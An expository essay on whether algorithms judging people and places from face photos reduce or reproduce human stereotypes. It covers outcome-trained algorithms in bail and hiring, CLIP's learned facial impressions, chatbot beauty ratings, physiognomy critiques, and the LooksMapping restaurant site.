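Redi and colleagues limit their claims to bars and cafés in Austin and note that ambiance and people's perceptions of it vary between countries. They also stress that the comparison depended on features with a plain meaning. At the time, computer vision was moving towards deep-learning systems that were more accurate but harder to interpret, and they could not have used one to compare sunglasses with smiles.

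### The wider case for training on outcomes

Economists and legal scholars have made a similar argument about decisions with much more at stake. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that an algorithm that predicts how well job applicants will perform treats race or sex as one more possible predictor, and will not use it if it does not help to predict performance. Recruiters behaved differently in an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which applicants with typically African-American names were much less likely to get a call back than applicants with similar CVs and common white names.

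Sometimes sex or race does help predict the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that wants managers who will stay a long time and has data showing that women leave sooner. An algorithm trained on these data will favour men, which is discrimination under American law, just as it would be if a person did it. So training on outcomes removes only the generalisations about sex or race that the data do not support.

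Hiding sex and race from the algorithm, an obvious precaution, can make matters worse. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm whose managers rate salesmen sensibly and give every saleswoman the lowest mark. Without data on sex, the algorithm has to treat a low mark the same way for everybody, so it will underestimate the women's future sales. If the data include sex, it can learn that the marks predict sales only for men and disregard them for women.

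Research on bail provides some of the strongest evidence that an algorithm can improve on people in this way. American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial partly by guessing whether they will miss court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do after release. In New York, using the algorithm to rank defendants by risk would in principle have allowed courts to jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. The share of African-Americans and Hispanics among those jailed could also have fallen.

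The algorithm did this without being given race or ethnicity, according to *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, published by the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance. Judges had released about half of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. People in that group failed to appear in court 3.6 times as often as defendants in general.

The bail researchers also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, much as Redi and colleagues examined people's ratings separately from those made on the spot. The bail researchers concluded that judges appeared to treat "noise" as signal. The respondents in Austin who judged friendliness by smiles seem to have made a similar error.

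According to Digital Trends, Xingjie Wei and David Stillwell found something similar when they studied the profile pictures of 1,122 Facebook users who had taken an IQ test, and trained an algorithm to predict the scores. People see smiling and glasses as signs of intelligence, and a face too close to the camera as a sign of low intelligence, but none of these reliably indicated the scores. The users had taken the test themselves, so observers' impressions of them could not have affected the scores.

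In medicine, training an algorithm on patients' own reports instead of experts' labels has reduced a racial gap. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale that dates from the 1950s. Among patients with the same grade, Black patients and those with low incomes report more pain, which led some researchers to suspect causes outside the knee, such as stress. Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes an algorithm that Jure Leskovec and his collaborators trained on X-rays from more than 4,000 patients to predict the pain patients reported. Its predictions accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9% for the radiologists' grades. The X-rays contained signs of pain that the old scale missed, and an algorithm trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would not have been trained to find them.

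### When the data come from prejudiced people

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) presents a class of cases in which the more biased a decision-maker is against a group, the more favourable an algorithm trained on data from that decision-maker is to the group. The paper calls this bias reversal. Critics of such systems often assume instead that an algorithm trained on data from prejudiced people must inherit the prejudice.

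Suppose, for example, that a manager hires men who score at least 60 out of 100 at interview but requires 80 from women. The scores do predict sales, but the firm does not keep them. The women hired will on average sell more than the men, because they had to be better to get the job. An algorithm trained on the sales of people the firm has hired will then predict higher sales for female applicants. But if the firm trains it on the manager's annual assessments, and the manager marks women down there too, the algorithm will learn to do the same. The manager's prejudice then affects the label the algorithm has to predict as well as who is in the data.

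The researchers in Austin chose the bars and cafés at random from those with enough profile pictures, so prejudice about particular places had little chance to affect the sample. Any prejudice in the data more likely came from the on-the-spot ratings, because the observers could see the customers. Kleinberg and colleagues make their own argument depend on the data, writing that an algorithm removes human bias "conditional on getting objectives and data right".

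They also think that discrimination is easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person. A recruiter may lie about why an applicant failed, or may not know. If the firm has kept the algorithm and its training data, an investigator can change the applicant's recorded sex, run the algorithm again and see whether the answer changes. Algorithms can also be easier to fix. Sendhil Mullainathan writes in The New York Times' *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* that he and his colleagues had built a prototype to correct a racially biased algorithm used by health systems, and that its manufacturer had done the same. Training people to overcome implicit bias appears to have a modest effect at best.

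An algorithm may even reduce stereotyping by the people who use it. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which some child protection workers could see an algorithm's risk score when deciding whether to investigate a family. Access to the score reduced the racial disparity in investigations among children with below-median risk scores. One proposed explanation is that workers rely on stereotypes when they have no outside standard, which the score provided. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

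The right objective depends on what the algorithm is for, and two of the uses that Redi and colleagues propose would need different ones. One is to recommend a venue for a party from the guests' profile pictures. Ratings made at the venue are a sensible target for this, because the guests will spend the evening there. The other is to choose the best faces for a business, such as those on a coffee shop's web page. People who look at the page have not yet been to the shop, and its owner cares about what they will infer from the faces. An algorithm for this purpose would have to learn people's associations, including any mistaken ones about gender and race.

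## The view that image models learn the stereotypes people hold

Vision-language models may have learned people's associations with faces from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures used to train them, without anyone intending it. People who hold a stereotype tend to choose pictures and words that fit it. For example, a magazine might illustrate an article about romance with a white couple, and a picture agency might label a smiling older man "trusted adviser". On this view, a model trained on enough such material will judge strangers' faces much as people do and reproduce their prejudices.

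For an image model to learn the stereotypes people hold, the captions it is trained on must contain those associations, and the model must learn them in training. Its judgements must also resemble people's. They might not, even if the first two conditions are met, because captions also reflect news, advertising and facts about who does what.

### How training brings pictures and phrases together

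The most studied model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One part of it turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and another turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Each list can be treated as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows align. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

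Contrastive training presents the model with a batch of pictures and their captions. It then adjusts both parts so that each picture ends up closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, set out the quantity that training tries to reduce. For picture i it is

loss = −ln( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

- sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j.
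- τ is the temperature, which the model also learns. The lower it is, the more a small difference in similarity matters.

The fraction is effectively the probability that the model picks the right caption for the picture. The full loss also includes a corresponding term for picking the right picture for each caption.

Suppose a batch contains a couple at a candlelit table, captioned "date night", and a man at a desk, captioned "accountant at work". The first picture has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 to the other, and τ is 0.1. The probability of picking the right caption is then 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. If training changes the similarities to 0.40 and 0.15, the probability rises to 0.92 and the loss falls to 0.08.

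Al Sahili and colleagues point out that training uses no demographic labels, so any social associations must come from the text. If "date night" accompanies pictures of women more often than "accountant at work" does, long hair and make-up will help to distinguish the two captions, and training will strengthen the link between those features and "date night". A new portrait of a woman, even one who is an accountant, will then lie slightly closer to "date night" than a similar portrait of a man.

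### From similarity to a judgement

To measure how strongly such a model associates a face with trustworthiness, researchers can compute the similarity between the face photo and the phrase "a photo of a trustworthy person". Some phrases are close to almost any portrait, so it helps to subtract the photo's similarity to an opposite phrase. In an invented example with lists of only two numbers, each scaled so that its arrow has length 1, "trustworthy" is (0.6, 0.8) and "devious" is (1, 0).

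| Face | Its numbers | Similarity to "trustworthy" | Similarity to "devious" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 | 0.80 | +0.16 |
| B | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.16 |

The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, so the first similarity for face A is 0.80 × 0.6 + 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.96. The model rates A as more trustworthy because A's picture resembles pictures that appear with words like "trustworthy", and the rating uses no information about how either person behaves.

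Researchers can also start with a word and look at which faces a model matches to it. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested four versions of CLIP this way, using words from several categories. For each word, the researchers retrieved the 100 closest faces from the FairFace collection and examined their demographic mix.

A small bias in the score for one face can matter more when the task is to judge a bar from a sheet of pictures. Suppose women's pictures score 0.02 higher on "romantic" than men's on average, while pictures of people of the same gender typically differ from their average by 0.05. For a single face, the effect of gender is small compared with other differences. But if one bar's sheet has 20 women and 5 men and another's has 5 women and 20 men, their average scores will differ by 0.012 because of gender, while the typical chance error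 in an average of 25 pictures is only 0.01.

### What the captions contain

OpenAI has not released the data it used to train CLIP, but researchers can examine LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures that others have used to train similar models. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find about 200 million people in it and estimate their gender and race. They looked for captions with any of 63 crime-related words. Men appeared beside these words 57% more often than their share of the collection would suggest, Black people 51% more often and Middle Eastern people 206% more often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often.

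Many of these captions may come from news reports about particular events, so the figures don't show that the caption writers were prejudiced. Whether they were prejudiced makes little difference to training, which rewards the model for using whatever helps it match pictures with captions.

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether such patterns appear in the model. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and counted how often each appeared beside pictures of women and of men. They then measured whether a CLIP model trained on the collection placed each word closer to pictures of women or of men. The two measures correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test pictures. Simple counts of who appeared beside each word predicted roughly 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar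 data.

This is good evidence for the mechanism in the case of gender, although the researchers did not retrain a model on altered captions to check that its associations changed. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough beside people who were not white. The link between "sailor" and men also need not come from a stereotype that people hold. Most sailors are men, and a model would learn the same link from accurately captioned photographs of sailors, so testing whether models learn people's impressions requires asking people what their impressions are.

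### A million impressions of people who do not exist

Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, collected an unusually large set of judgements about faces. They used software to generate 1,004 realistic faces and had people rate them on 34 attributes, such as age, attractiveness and trustworthiness. At least 30 people rated each face on each attribute by moving a slider between opposite descriptions, for a total of more than a million judgements. They released the results as the One Million Impressions dataset.

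*Deep models of superficial face judgments* also describes a model trained on the ratings. The paper reports that the model could predict how people would judge a new face, with accuracy that approached the agreement among the raters. The model could also alter a photograph so that people would find the face more trustworthy, for example.

The faces are not of real people, so none of them is honest or dishonest, and the model could only learn how honest they look. In lens model terms, the data show which cues people use but not whether those cues are valid. The data are therefore a poor guide to character, but they work very well for testing whether another model shares people's impressions.

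Unlike the model that Peterson and colleagues trained, CLIP had no such ratings to learn from.

### Forty-three models compared with people

*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) tested 43 versions of CLIP on the same 1,004 faces. Nine came from OpenAI, five had received further training on faces, and another team had trained the other 29 on datasets of different sizes. For each face, the researchers subtracted its similarity to one phrase, such as "a photo of someone who is devious", from its similarity to the opposite phrase. They used words like "shy" rather than "not outgoing" because adding "not" tends to have little effect on CLIP's output. They calculated the rank correlation between each model's scores and the average human ratings.

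The table gives some of the results for 27 models that differ in the amount of training data. Each figure is an average over nine models.

| Impression | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2.3 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Male or female | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Cute | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
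| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Dominant | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Black | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| White | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The models' judgements were closest to people's on the attributes that people agreed about most. Across the 34 attributes, the level of human agreement correlated with how closely the models matched people, at 0.72 to 0.76 in the three families of models. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the more widely people share an impression, the more likely a model is to learn it. This fits the mechanism well, since a widely shared impression will appear in many people's captions, while idiosyncratic ones will tend to cancel out.

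Averaging over 30 raters removes most of the noise in the ratings, though the remaining noise could explain part of this result. Even if two raters' scores correlated at only 0.1, the average of 30 would have a reliability of about 0.77, and a perfect model could still correlate with it at about 0.88. The low figures for trustworthiness and dominance need some other explanation.

A more serious alternative explanation is that some attributes are visible in the photograph. People agree about whether someone is smiling because they can see it, and so can whoever writes the caption. The attributes at the top of the table may therefore be easy for both people and models, without any stereotype passing from one to the other. The best evidence that models learn stereotypes comes from traits that a photograph cannot show, such as intelligence. Models trained on 400 million image-caption pairs or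 more match people's judgements of intelligence moderately well. Nobody can see how clever a generated face is, so these models must have learned some of the signs that people associate with cleverness.

Models trained on more data generally judged faces more like people do. Averaged over all 34 attributes, the correlation with people's judgements rose by about 0.11 between the smallest dataset and the largest, whereas the size of the model made no detectable difference. Trustworthiness showed the largest increase. Wolfe and colleagues write that impressions of unobservable traits such as trustworthiness and sexuality emerge only with the largest dataset. This is true of trustworthiness, but their own correlations for sexuality and intelligence are well above zero with 80 million pairs. The correlation for how alert a face looks, however, was negative throughout and fell to −0.29 with the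 most data.

The results for race don't fit this view well. People agree closely about which faces look white, yet the models' scores for "white" were unrelated to people's ratings, and those for "Black" matched them less well than the agreement among raters would suggest. One likely reason is that captions seldom mention that someone is white. The researchers also had no opposite for "someone who is white", so they compared it with just "someone". If most people in the training pictures are white, the model may barely distinguish the two phrases. These scores are therefore a poor test of whether a model can tell faces apart by race, and they don't rule out that skin colour affects its other judgements.

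The impressions were also connected in partly different ways. For people, looking trustworthy went with looking cute, while in the version of CLIP that the researchers examined most closely, it went with looking smart and happy. A correlation of 0.36 means moderate agreement about trustworthiness, which is possible even if two judges use different cues. The raters' backgrounds also matter. They reflected the population of the United States, so most were white.

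### Portraits from an image generator

Wolfe and colleagues also examined image generators that use CLIP to interpret their instructions. They had one such generator, Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, make 25 portraits of "someone who is white" and 25 of "someone who is black". To rate the portraits without hiring more people, they used a separate image-recognition network. They fitted weights that predicted the human ratings of the 1,004 faces, then applied those weights to the portraits.

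The white portraits scored higher on 13 of the 34 attributes, including dominance (by 1.75 standard deviations), memorability (1.43), electability (1.00), attractiveness (0.95) and happiness (0.72). The Black portraits scored as heavier and more liberal. The two groups did not differ significantly in how smart or trustworthy they looked, although these traits are among the most important in discussions of racial stereotypes.

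Some of these results are more convincing than others. To check their method, the researchers asked the generator for attractive and ugly people, for example, and tested whether the weights separated the two sets. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the weights scored 0.98 for attractiveness but only 0.48 for memorability and 0.12 for trustworthiness. The difference in attractiveness is therefore fairly reliable, but finding no difference in trustworthiness is weak evidence that none exists. The weights also come from human ratings, so if the raters found darker faces less attractive, the weights could give a Black portrait a lower score than an otherwise equally flattering white one. Wolfe and colleagues reply that many of the links they found are absent from the human data, which suggests that those at least come from the generator.

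### The same training on different data

If models simply absorbed society's stereotypes, those trained in the same way on different parts of the web should have similar biases. Al Sahili and colleagues tested this by comparing OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, a family of open models trained with the same loss on public LAION data. Both come in a small and a large version. The researchers gave each model photographs of people and a choice of phrases, some about crime, and recorded which phrase was closest to each picture.

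Skew is the relative gap between two groups. If a model matches 12% of Black men and 8% of white men to a crime phrase, the skew is (12 − 8) / 8 = 0.5. For race, the reported skew is the average over all pairs of groups. The table gives the skew on crime phrases for FairFace, a set of close-up portraits, and for PATA, a smaller set that shows people in scenes such as offices.

| Model | Training pairs | Gender, portraits | Race, portraits | Gender, scenes | Race, scenes |
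|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 400 million | 1.19 | 1.81 | 1.09 | 3.59 |
| CLIP, large | 400 million | 0.23 | 5.28 | 0.20 | 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 400 million | 0.45 | 1.64 | 1.86 | 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 400 million | 2.18 | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.18 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 2 billion | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.98 | 1.34 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 2 billion | 2.65 | 4.02 | 1.24 | 4.64 |

The large version of CLIP had about 80% less gender skew than the small one on both sets of pictures. Its race skew was almost three times as high on the portraits and less than half as high on the scenes. When OpenCLIP was trained on 400 million pairs, the large version had more gender and race skew than the small one on both sets. With 2 billion pairs, the large version again had more race skew on both sets, but more gender skew only on the portraits.

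The source of the data also made a large difference. Among the large models trained on 400 million pairs, OpenCLIP had more than nine times the gender skew of CLIP. Its race skew was lower than CLIP's on the portraits but higher on the scenes. An engineer who checked only gender skew on the portraits would choose the large CLIP model, which had the highest race skew for portraits in the table.

These ratios are unstable because the models chose a crime phrase for only 3% to 13% of pictures. At such low rates, a small difference between groups produces a large skew. For example, rates of 1% and 4% give a skew of 3. Still, several of the changes are large and appear with both sets of pictures. Al Sahili and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison, so a higher skew in their study shows that a model treats groups less equally, but not whether it is more or less like people.

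Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, studied a much larger sample of 131 CLIP models and reached a similar conclusion about the training data. They measured whether words and pictures for one group lay closer to pleasant things than those for another. The training dataset predicted the results best, and the design of the model hardly mattered. Datasets that engineers had filtered to improve a model's performance tended to produce more bias. In about 79% of 3,406 tests, the association ran in the same direction as it does in people, though this total includes harmless cases such as preferring flowers to insects.

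People generally associate pleasant things more with women than with men. But in two of the settings that Ghate and colleagues tested, models that did better on ordinary image tasks leaned more towards men. The view therefore needs some qualification, because although the associations models learn from their data are often people's stereotypes, the selection and filtering of web pages can produce a bias that most people do not share.

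### Chatbots in 2025 and 2026

People now mostly put such questions to chatbots, which get a good deal of further training after learning from web data. Robin Kramer, a psychologist at the University of Lincoln, expected ChatGPT to judge faces somewhat as people do because its training data presumably included many faces, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*. Kramer (2025), in *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*, tested this with an existing set of portraits and found that ChatGPT's judgements of attractiveness, dominance and trustworthiness were in line with people's. Some of the tests paired faces from opposite ends of the human ratings, which makes agreement easier than with ordinary faces.

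Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) cover the whole range of faces, though only for attractiveness. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, they asked GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 to rate 102 portraits from 1 to 7, and compared the ratings with those of 2,513 people. They showed each model one face at a time and repeated the ratings 6 to 41 times, depending on how much the model's answers varied. The researchers work for a company that sells beauty advice, so they have an interest in the subject, though not obviously in a particular result.

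All four models gave higher ratings than people did, with averages between 4.4 and 5.2 compared with 3.0, but they ranked the faces in much the same order. Three of the models had a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the average human rating, and the fourth, Grok, had one of 0.58. A typical person's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average of everyone else's, so by this measure most of the chatbots matched the general opinion better than a typical person did.

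The models were less like people on gender. With age and ethnicity held constant, people rated men's faces 0.65 points lower than women's, while the chatbots rated them only about 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. All four chatbots also rated Black faces higher relative to white faces than people did, by 0.34 to 0.44 points. The models avoided the ends of the scale, but this cannot fully explain the differences. A narrower range of scores would shrink gaps of every kind, yet the models' ratings fell with the age of the face about as steeply as people's did, except for a slightly gentler slope in Grok.

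Training chatbots to be agreeable may have reduced the gender gap, but Grandas and colleagues did not test the models before that training. Gemini also departed from the general pattern by rating West Asian faces 0.7 to 0.8 points below white, Black and East Asian ones. The set contained only about ten West Asian faces, so the result may depend on those particular people. To avoid this problem, experimenters prefer to change only the race of a face.

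Gender and race may not be the cues that most influence such models' judgements. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) had six open models judge generated portraits on traits such as honesty and wealth, and found that age and body type made about twice as much difference as ethnicity or gender.

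## The view that such judgements should not be automated

Some critics object to the very task of judging a place from its visitors' faces, however well people or algorithms do it. They argue that reading taste, class or character from faces is physiognomy, the old belief that outward appearance reveals inner nature. They think nobody should build software to do this, so they consider it irrelevant whether people or software stereotype more.

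### The argument

*Physiognomy's New Clothes* (Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov, 2017) argues against two papers that claimed to predict criminality from faces with deep learning. In one of them, the printed examples of "non-criminals" seem to be smiling faintly while the "criminals" are not, so the software may have learned little more than facial expression. The essay warns that an engineer can easily train a machine to do a task well without anyone understanding what the task measures. If the data contain human prejudice, the results can present it as an objective finding.

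Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, agree with this criticism but think it does not go far enough, because a developer could answer it by collecting better photographs. Their own argument, which is meant to hold however good the data are, is roughly as follows.

1. Physiognomy is the practice of inferring people's inner characteristics from their outer appearance.
2. Software that infers someone's character, abilities, protected status or future from their body or behaviour does the same thing. Stark and Hutson call it physiognomic AI.
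3. Nobody can reliably judge character in this way, and it is unjust to try, because such judgements help to keep up racist, sexist and classist hierarchies.
4. Software makes the practice worse by applying it to far more people and giving it the authority of science.
5. Better data, human review and equal treatment of groups would improve the procedure without removing the injustice, so lawmakers should ban the practice.

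To explain the last step, Stark and Hutson imagine phrenologists measuring skulls throughout public life, with a supervisor checking each measurement. The supervisor would make the process more careful, but it would still be phrenology. They write that subjecting everyone to it equally "also misses the point".

They also describe a precedent for the Austin method. Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician and eugenicist, made composite portraits of people charged with crimes to find the features of a criminal character. He failed, but his work helped to turn physiognomy from judging individuals towards looking for outward signs of a "group character". Redi and colleagues likewise averaged the features of 25 visitors to characterise a bar. Unlike Galton, they checked their results against ratings made at the bars, and they were studying the kind of evening people have there, not criminality.

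The third step is the weakest as a claim about accuracy. A classifier can tell from people's profile pictures which of two brands they follow slightly better than chance, although Stark and Hutson write that these systems predict no better than random number generators. *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?*, in Scientific American, reports that people can guess a stranger's wealth from dating photographs about 57% of the time, but only 51.5% of the time from photographs taken under standardised conditions. As with personality, most of the information seems to lie in how people present themselves. This leaves little support for apps like the one McGill University describes, which told its tester that his broad jaw meant he commits long term.

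Stark and Hutson's definition of physiognomy includes an algorithm that relies on sunglasses and brightness, because it covers behaviour as well as bodies. They note that nineteenth-century physiognomists also judged clothing, gesture and decoration. But the wider the definition, the less plausible it is that every inference it covers is impossible, so the argument has to rest mainly on the moral claim. Anyone who agrees with Basu that an accurate belief can wrong a person has a reason to accept that claim, while someone who thinks that only false beliefs can do so will first want evidence that the inferences are mistaken.

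The definition is also hard to turn into a rule. Stark and Hutson regard even simple face detection as a crude physiognomic judgement, so the definition would cover a camera that focuses on faces. They accept that this groups apparently harmless technologies with harmful ones, but reply that many common technologies have always relied on physiognomic principles.

They dismiss the idea that algorithms could reduce human bias. "Physiognomic AI is to debiasing as guns are to disarming", they write, and they point out that phrenologists also believed they were making criminal justice fairer. The comparison with phrenologists is a good warning against trusting reformers' intentions, but it doesn't refute the research on bail, in which the algorithm used court records rather than faces.

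### Three replies

One objection to this view is that people judge strangers by their faces anyway. Stark and Hutson agree that the habit is deeply entrenched and often leads to mistakes, but find its automation more alarming. Scale matters, because a hundred people choosing a café will make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel out, whereas a single model can repeat the same mistake for every café in a city. But a model is easier to test for discrimination, as Kleinberg and colleagues argue. In any case, people's bad habit of judging strangers by their faces does not justify automating those judgements.

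A second reply is that measuring a stereotype is different from endorsing it. The One Million Impressions dataset records how trustworthy invented faces look to people, and without it Wolfe and colleagues could not have shown how closely CLIP's associations match those impressions. Stark and Hutson's definition includes inferences about "perceived character", so anyone applying it strictly would have to condemn some of the research that exposes the problem they describe.

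This reply is convincing only if researchers distinguish the impression a face gives from the person's actual traits. Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, question a study by Safra and colleagues, who used an algorithm to score the trustworthiness of faces in historical portraits. Such a score may predict how trustworthy a Tudor courtier looks to a modern viewer, but it gives no information about whether he was honest.

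The third reply concerns accessibility. Blind people often rely on alt text, a written description of an image that software reads aloud, but many images online have none. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reviews research in which blind and partially sighted users wanted detailed descriptions of people. On social networks, they wanted these to include gender, race and physical appearance. In other research, users thought concrete visual details were generally more appropriate than identity categories, except where identity was central to the picture.

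Facebook's automatic alt text, launched in 2016, shows how caution can make a system less useful. The company had 30 people pick out the prominent things in a sample of photographs, took the 200 most frequent concepts and removed 103 of them, including gender and words such as "young" and "happy". The system described a photograph of President Kennedy in his car moments before his assassination as "Ten people, car". The accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet called the feature "famously useless in the blind community". The exclusions also did not remove gender altogether, because the remaining 97 concepts included "beard" and "jewellery", which can serve as proxies for it.

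Stark and Hutson dismiss the accessibility argument in a sentence, as another example of the phrenologists' good intentions. This is too quick, because a ban on describing people would deny blind users information that sighted users get at a glance. But the argument supports description better than it supports inference. A blind person told that a bar has "mostly women in their twenties, several in party clothes" can form an impression of it much as a sighted person would, while one told that it is "a romantic bar" gets someone else's conclusion, along with whatever stereotype produced it.

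### LooksMapping

In 2025, Riley Walz, a 22-year-old programmer in San Francisco, launched LooksMapping, a website that did something close to the Austin task. It scored about 9,800 restaurants in Manhattan, Los Angeles and San Francisco by how attractive their customers looked, according to JTA's *How hot are the customers at NYC's Jewish restaurants?*. It also showed whether the customers tended to be young or old, and male or female.

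Walz's laptop ran over a weekend to collect 2.8 million Google Maps reviews from 1.5 million accounts, according to the New York Times article that Grunberg quotes in *Stopover*. The software found recognisable faces in 587,000 of the reviewers' profile pictures. Walz then used CLIP to match each picture to phrases such as "She is attractive and beautiful" and "She is unattractive and ugly", as heise online's *Map service* explains. The map showed an average score out of 10 for each restaurant with at least 50 faces, using red for attractive and blue for unattractive.

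The method lacks on-the-spot ratings, which the Austin researchers used as their standard of accuracy. The scores also describe only reviewers who use a picture of a face, not everyone who eats at a restaurant, as Kadet points out in *Meet NYC's Million-Dollar Outhouse!* Some of the results look arbitrary. Kiki's, a Greek restaurant in Manhattan, scored 8.2, while its neighbour Bacaro, with virtually the same clientele, scored 3.7. In San Francisco, some of the highest scores went to hot-pot restaurants and a kebab shop, which SFist's *Asinine Website Ranks SF Restaurant Patrons by Hotness Using AI* (2025) describes as strange.

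One likely reason is that the model's scores partly reflected the photographs rather than the people. Walz told The New York Times that it scored clear pictures and wedding dresses higher than blurry images (Ratliff, 2025, *This map will let you know where all the hotties are dining*). The scale may also exaggerate small differences. Averages of 50 or more faces should usually be close, yet restaurants in one part of Manhattan scored from 1.3 to 10 in a list published by the local news site I Love the Upper West Side. Walz may have stretched the averages to fill the scale.

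Critics objected most to where the low scores fell. Many of the low-scoring restaurants, shown in blue, were uptown, in poorer and more racially mixed neighbourhoods, and heise online singled out Harlem, where many Black and Hispanic people live. Ratliff's list of the five lowest-scoring restaurants in New York includes one in Harlem and one in East Harlem. The other three were in Midtown East, as was the highest-scoring restaurant. Five restaurants are too few to establish a pattern.

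The map cannot show whether the reviewers' race lowered the scores, because blurry pictures may be more common where people have cheaper phones, and age may also differ between neighbourhoods. But if photo quality is a proxy cue for race, the distinction matters little to a restaurant owner in Harlem, whose score may be low either way.

Walz acknowledged on the homepage that the model was "certainly biased", but defended it by writing that "we judge places by the people who go there. We always have." He called the site "a mirror held up to our collective vanity" and told The New York Times that it was making fun of AI. He told Kadet that he had built it in about a week for fun and would not necessarily recommend choosing a restaurant by it.

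The site worked well enough as satire, because it got people to talk about a habit they seldom admit to. The comparison with a mirror is less accurate, since CLIP models agree only moderately with people about who is attractive, and few diners would think worse of a restaurant because a reviewer's picture was out of focus. The site also used the faces of several hundred thousand people who had only posted restaurant reviews, and gave low scores to named businesses that had no part in the joke.

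### The uses proposed in 2015

Redi and colleagues had proposed two similar uses in earnest, recommending party venues from guests' pictures and choosing faces for a coffee shop's web page. Neither use would involve publishing a ranking of anyone's looks. A party host could also ask the guests' permission first, which Walz could not realistically do with half a million reviewers.

Automated judgements could still do harm that is harder to see. If a recommender had learned that groups with many Black guests tend to go to certain bars, it would recommend those bars to the next such group, and customers would become more segregated than their own tastes would make them. The guests could not know which bars had been left out. Accuracy would not prevent this, because each group that followed the advice would make the prediction look more accurate.

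In Austin, people associated romantic places with women and white faces. An algorithm that chose pictures to make a coffee shop's web page look romantic would therefore tend to leave out men and people of other races, and the owner might never learn why. The critics' argument is strongest here, because a more accurate model of people's associations would discriminate more effectively.

### Which errors hurt whom

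Critics often assume that stereotyped output harms people but don't measure the harm. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with errors in photo search, such as a picture of a woman wrongly appearing in a search for ovens. They distinguish pragmatic harm, a change in how people think of or treat a group, from experiential harm, how bad the error makes people feel.

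The researchers first asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects were stereotypically associated with men or women. An object counted if more than half of those asked about it agreed. Only 13 objects passed, including handbags and ties. Nobody chose keyboards, although earlier researchers had treated their association with men as a stereotype.

To test for pragmatic harm, the researchers showed 600 people a page of search results with one of three kinds of error. One group saw women wrongly labelled with an oven, another saw men with the same label, and a third saw women wrongly labelled with a neutral object such as a bowl. The groups did not differ significantly afterwards in their beliefs about women, their attitudes or how they labelled new pictures. But a single page of results is a weak test, because any such effect probably builds up over years.

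Experiential harm was easier to find. Participants rated how harmful they found different errors on a scale from 0 to 9. The table shows how much more harmful they rated errors that fit a stereotype than the alternatives.

| Comparison | Participants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype, compared with neutral | 100 | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| Fits the stereotype, compared with contradicts it | 100 | 0.73 | −0.16 |
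| Fits the stereotype, compared with neutral | 300 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fits the stereotype, compared with contradicts it | 300 | 0.25 | −0.34 |

The men's results in the smaller study could be due to chance. In the larger one, men were more upset by errors that contradicted a stereotype, mainly when the errors involved things people wear, such as lipstick wrongly detected on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these reactions reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that designers should give them less weight. So they do not think designers can simply minimise the harm that people report, because someone has to decide which complaints deserve a remedy.

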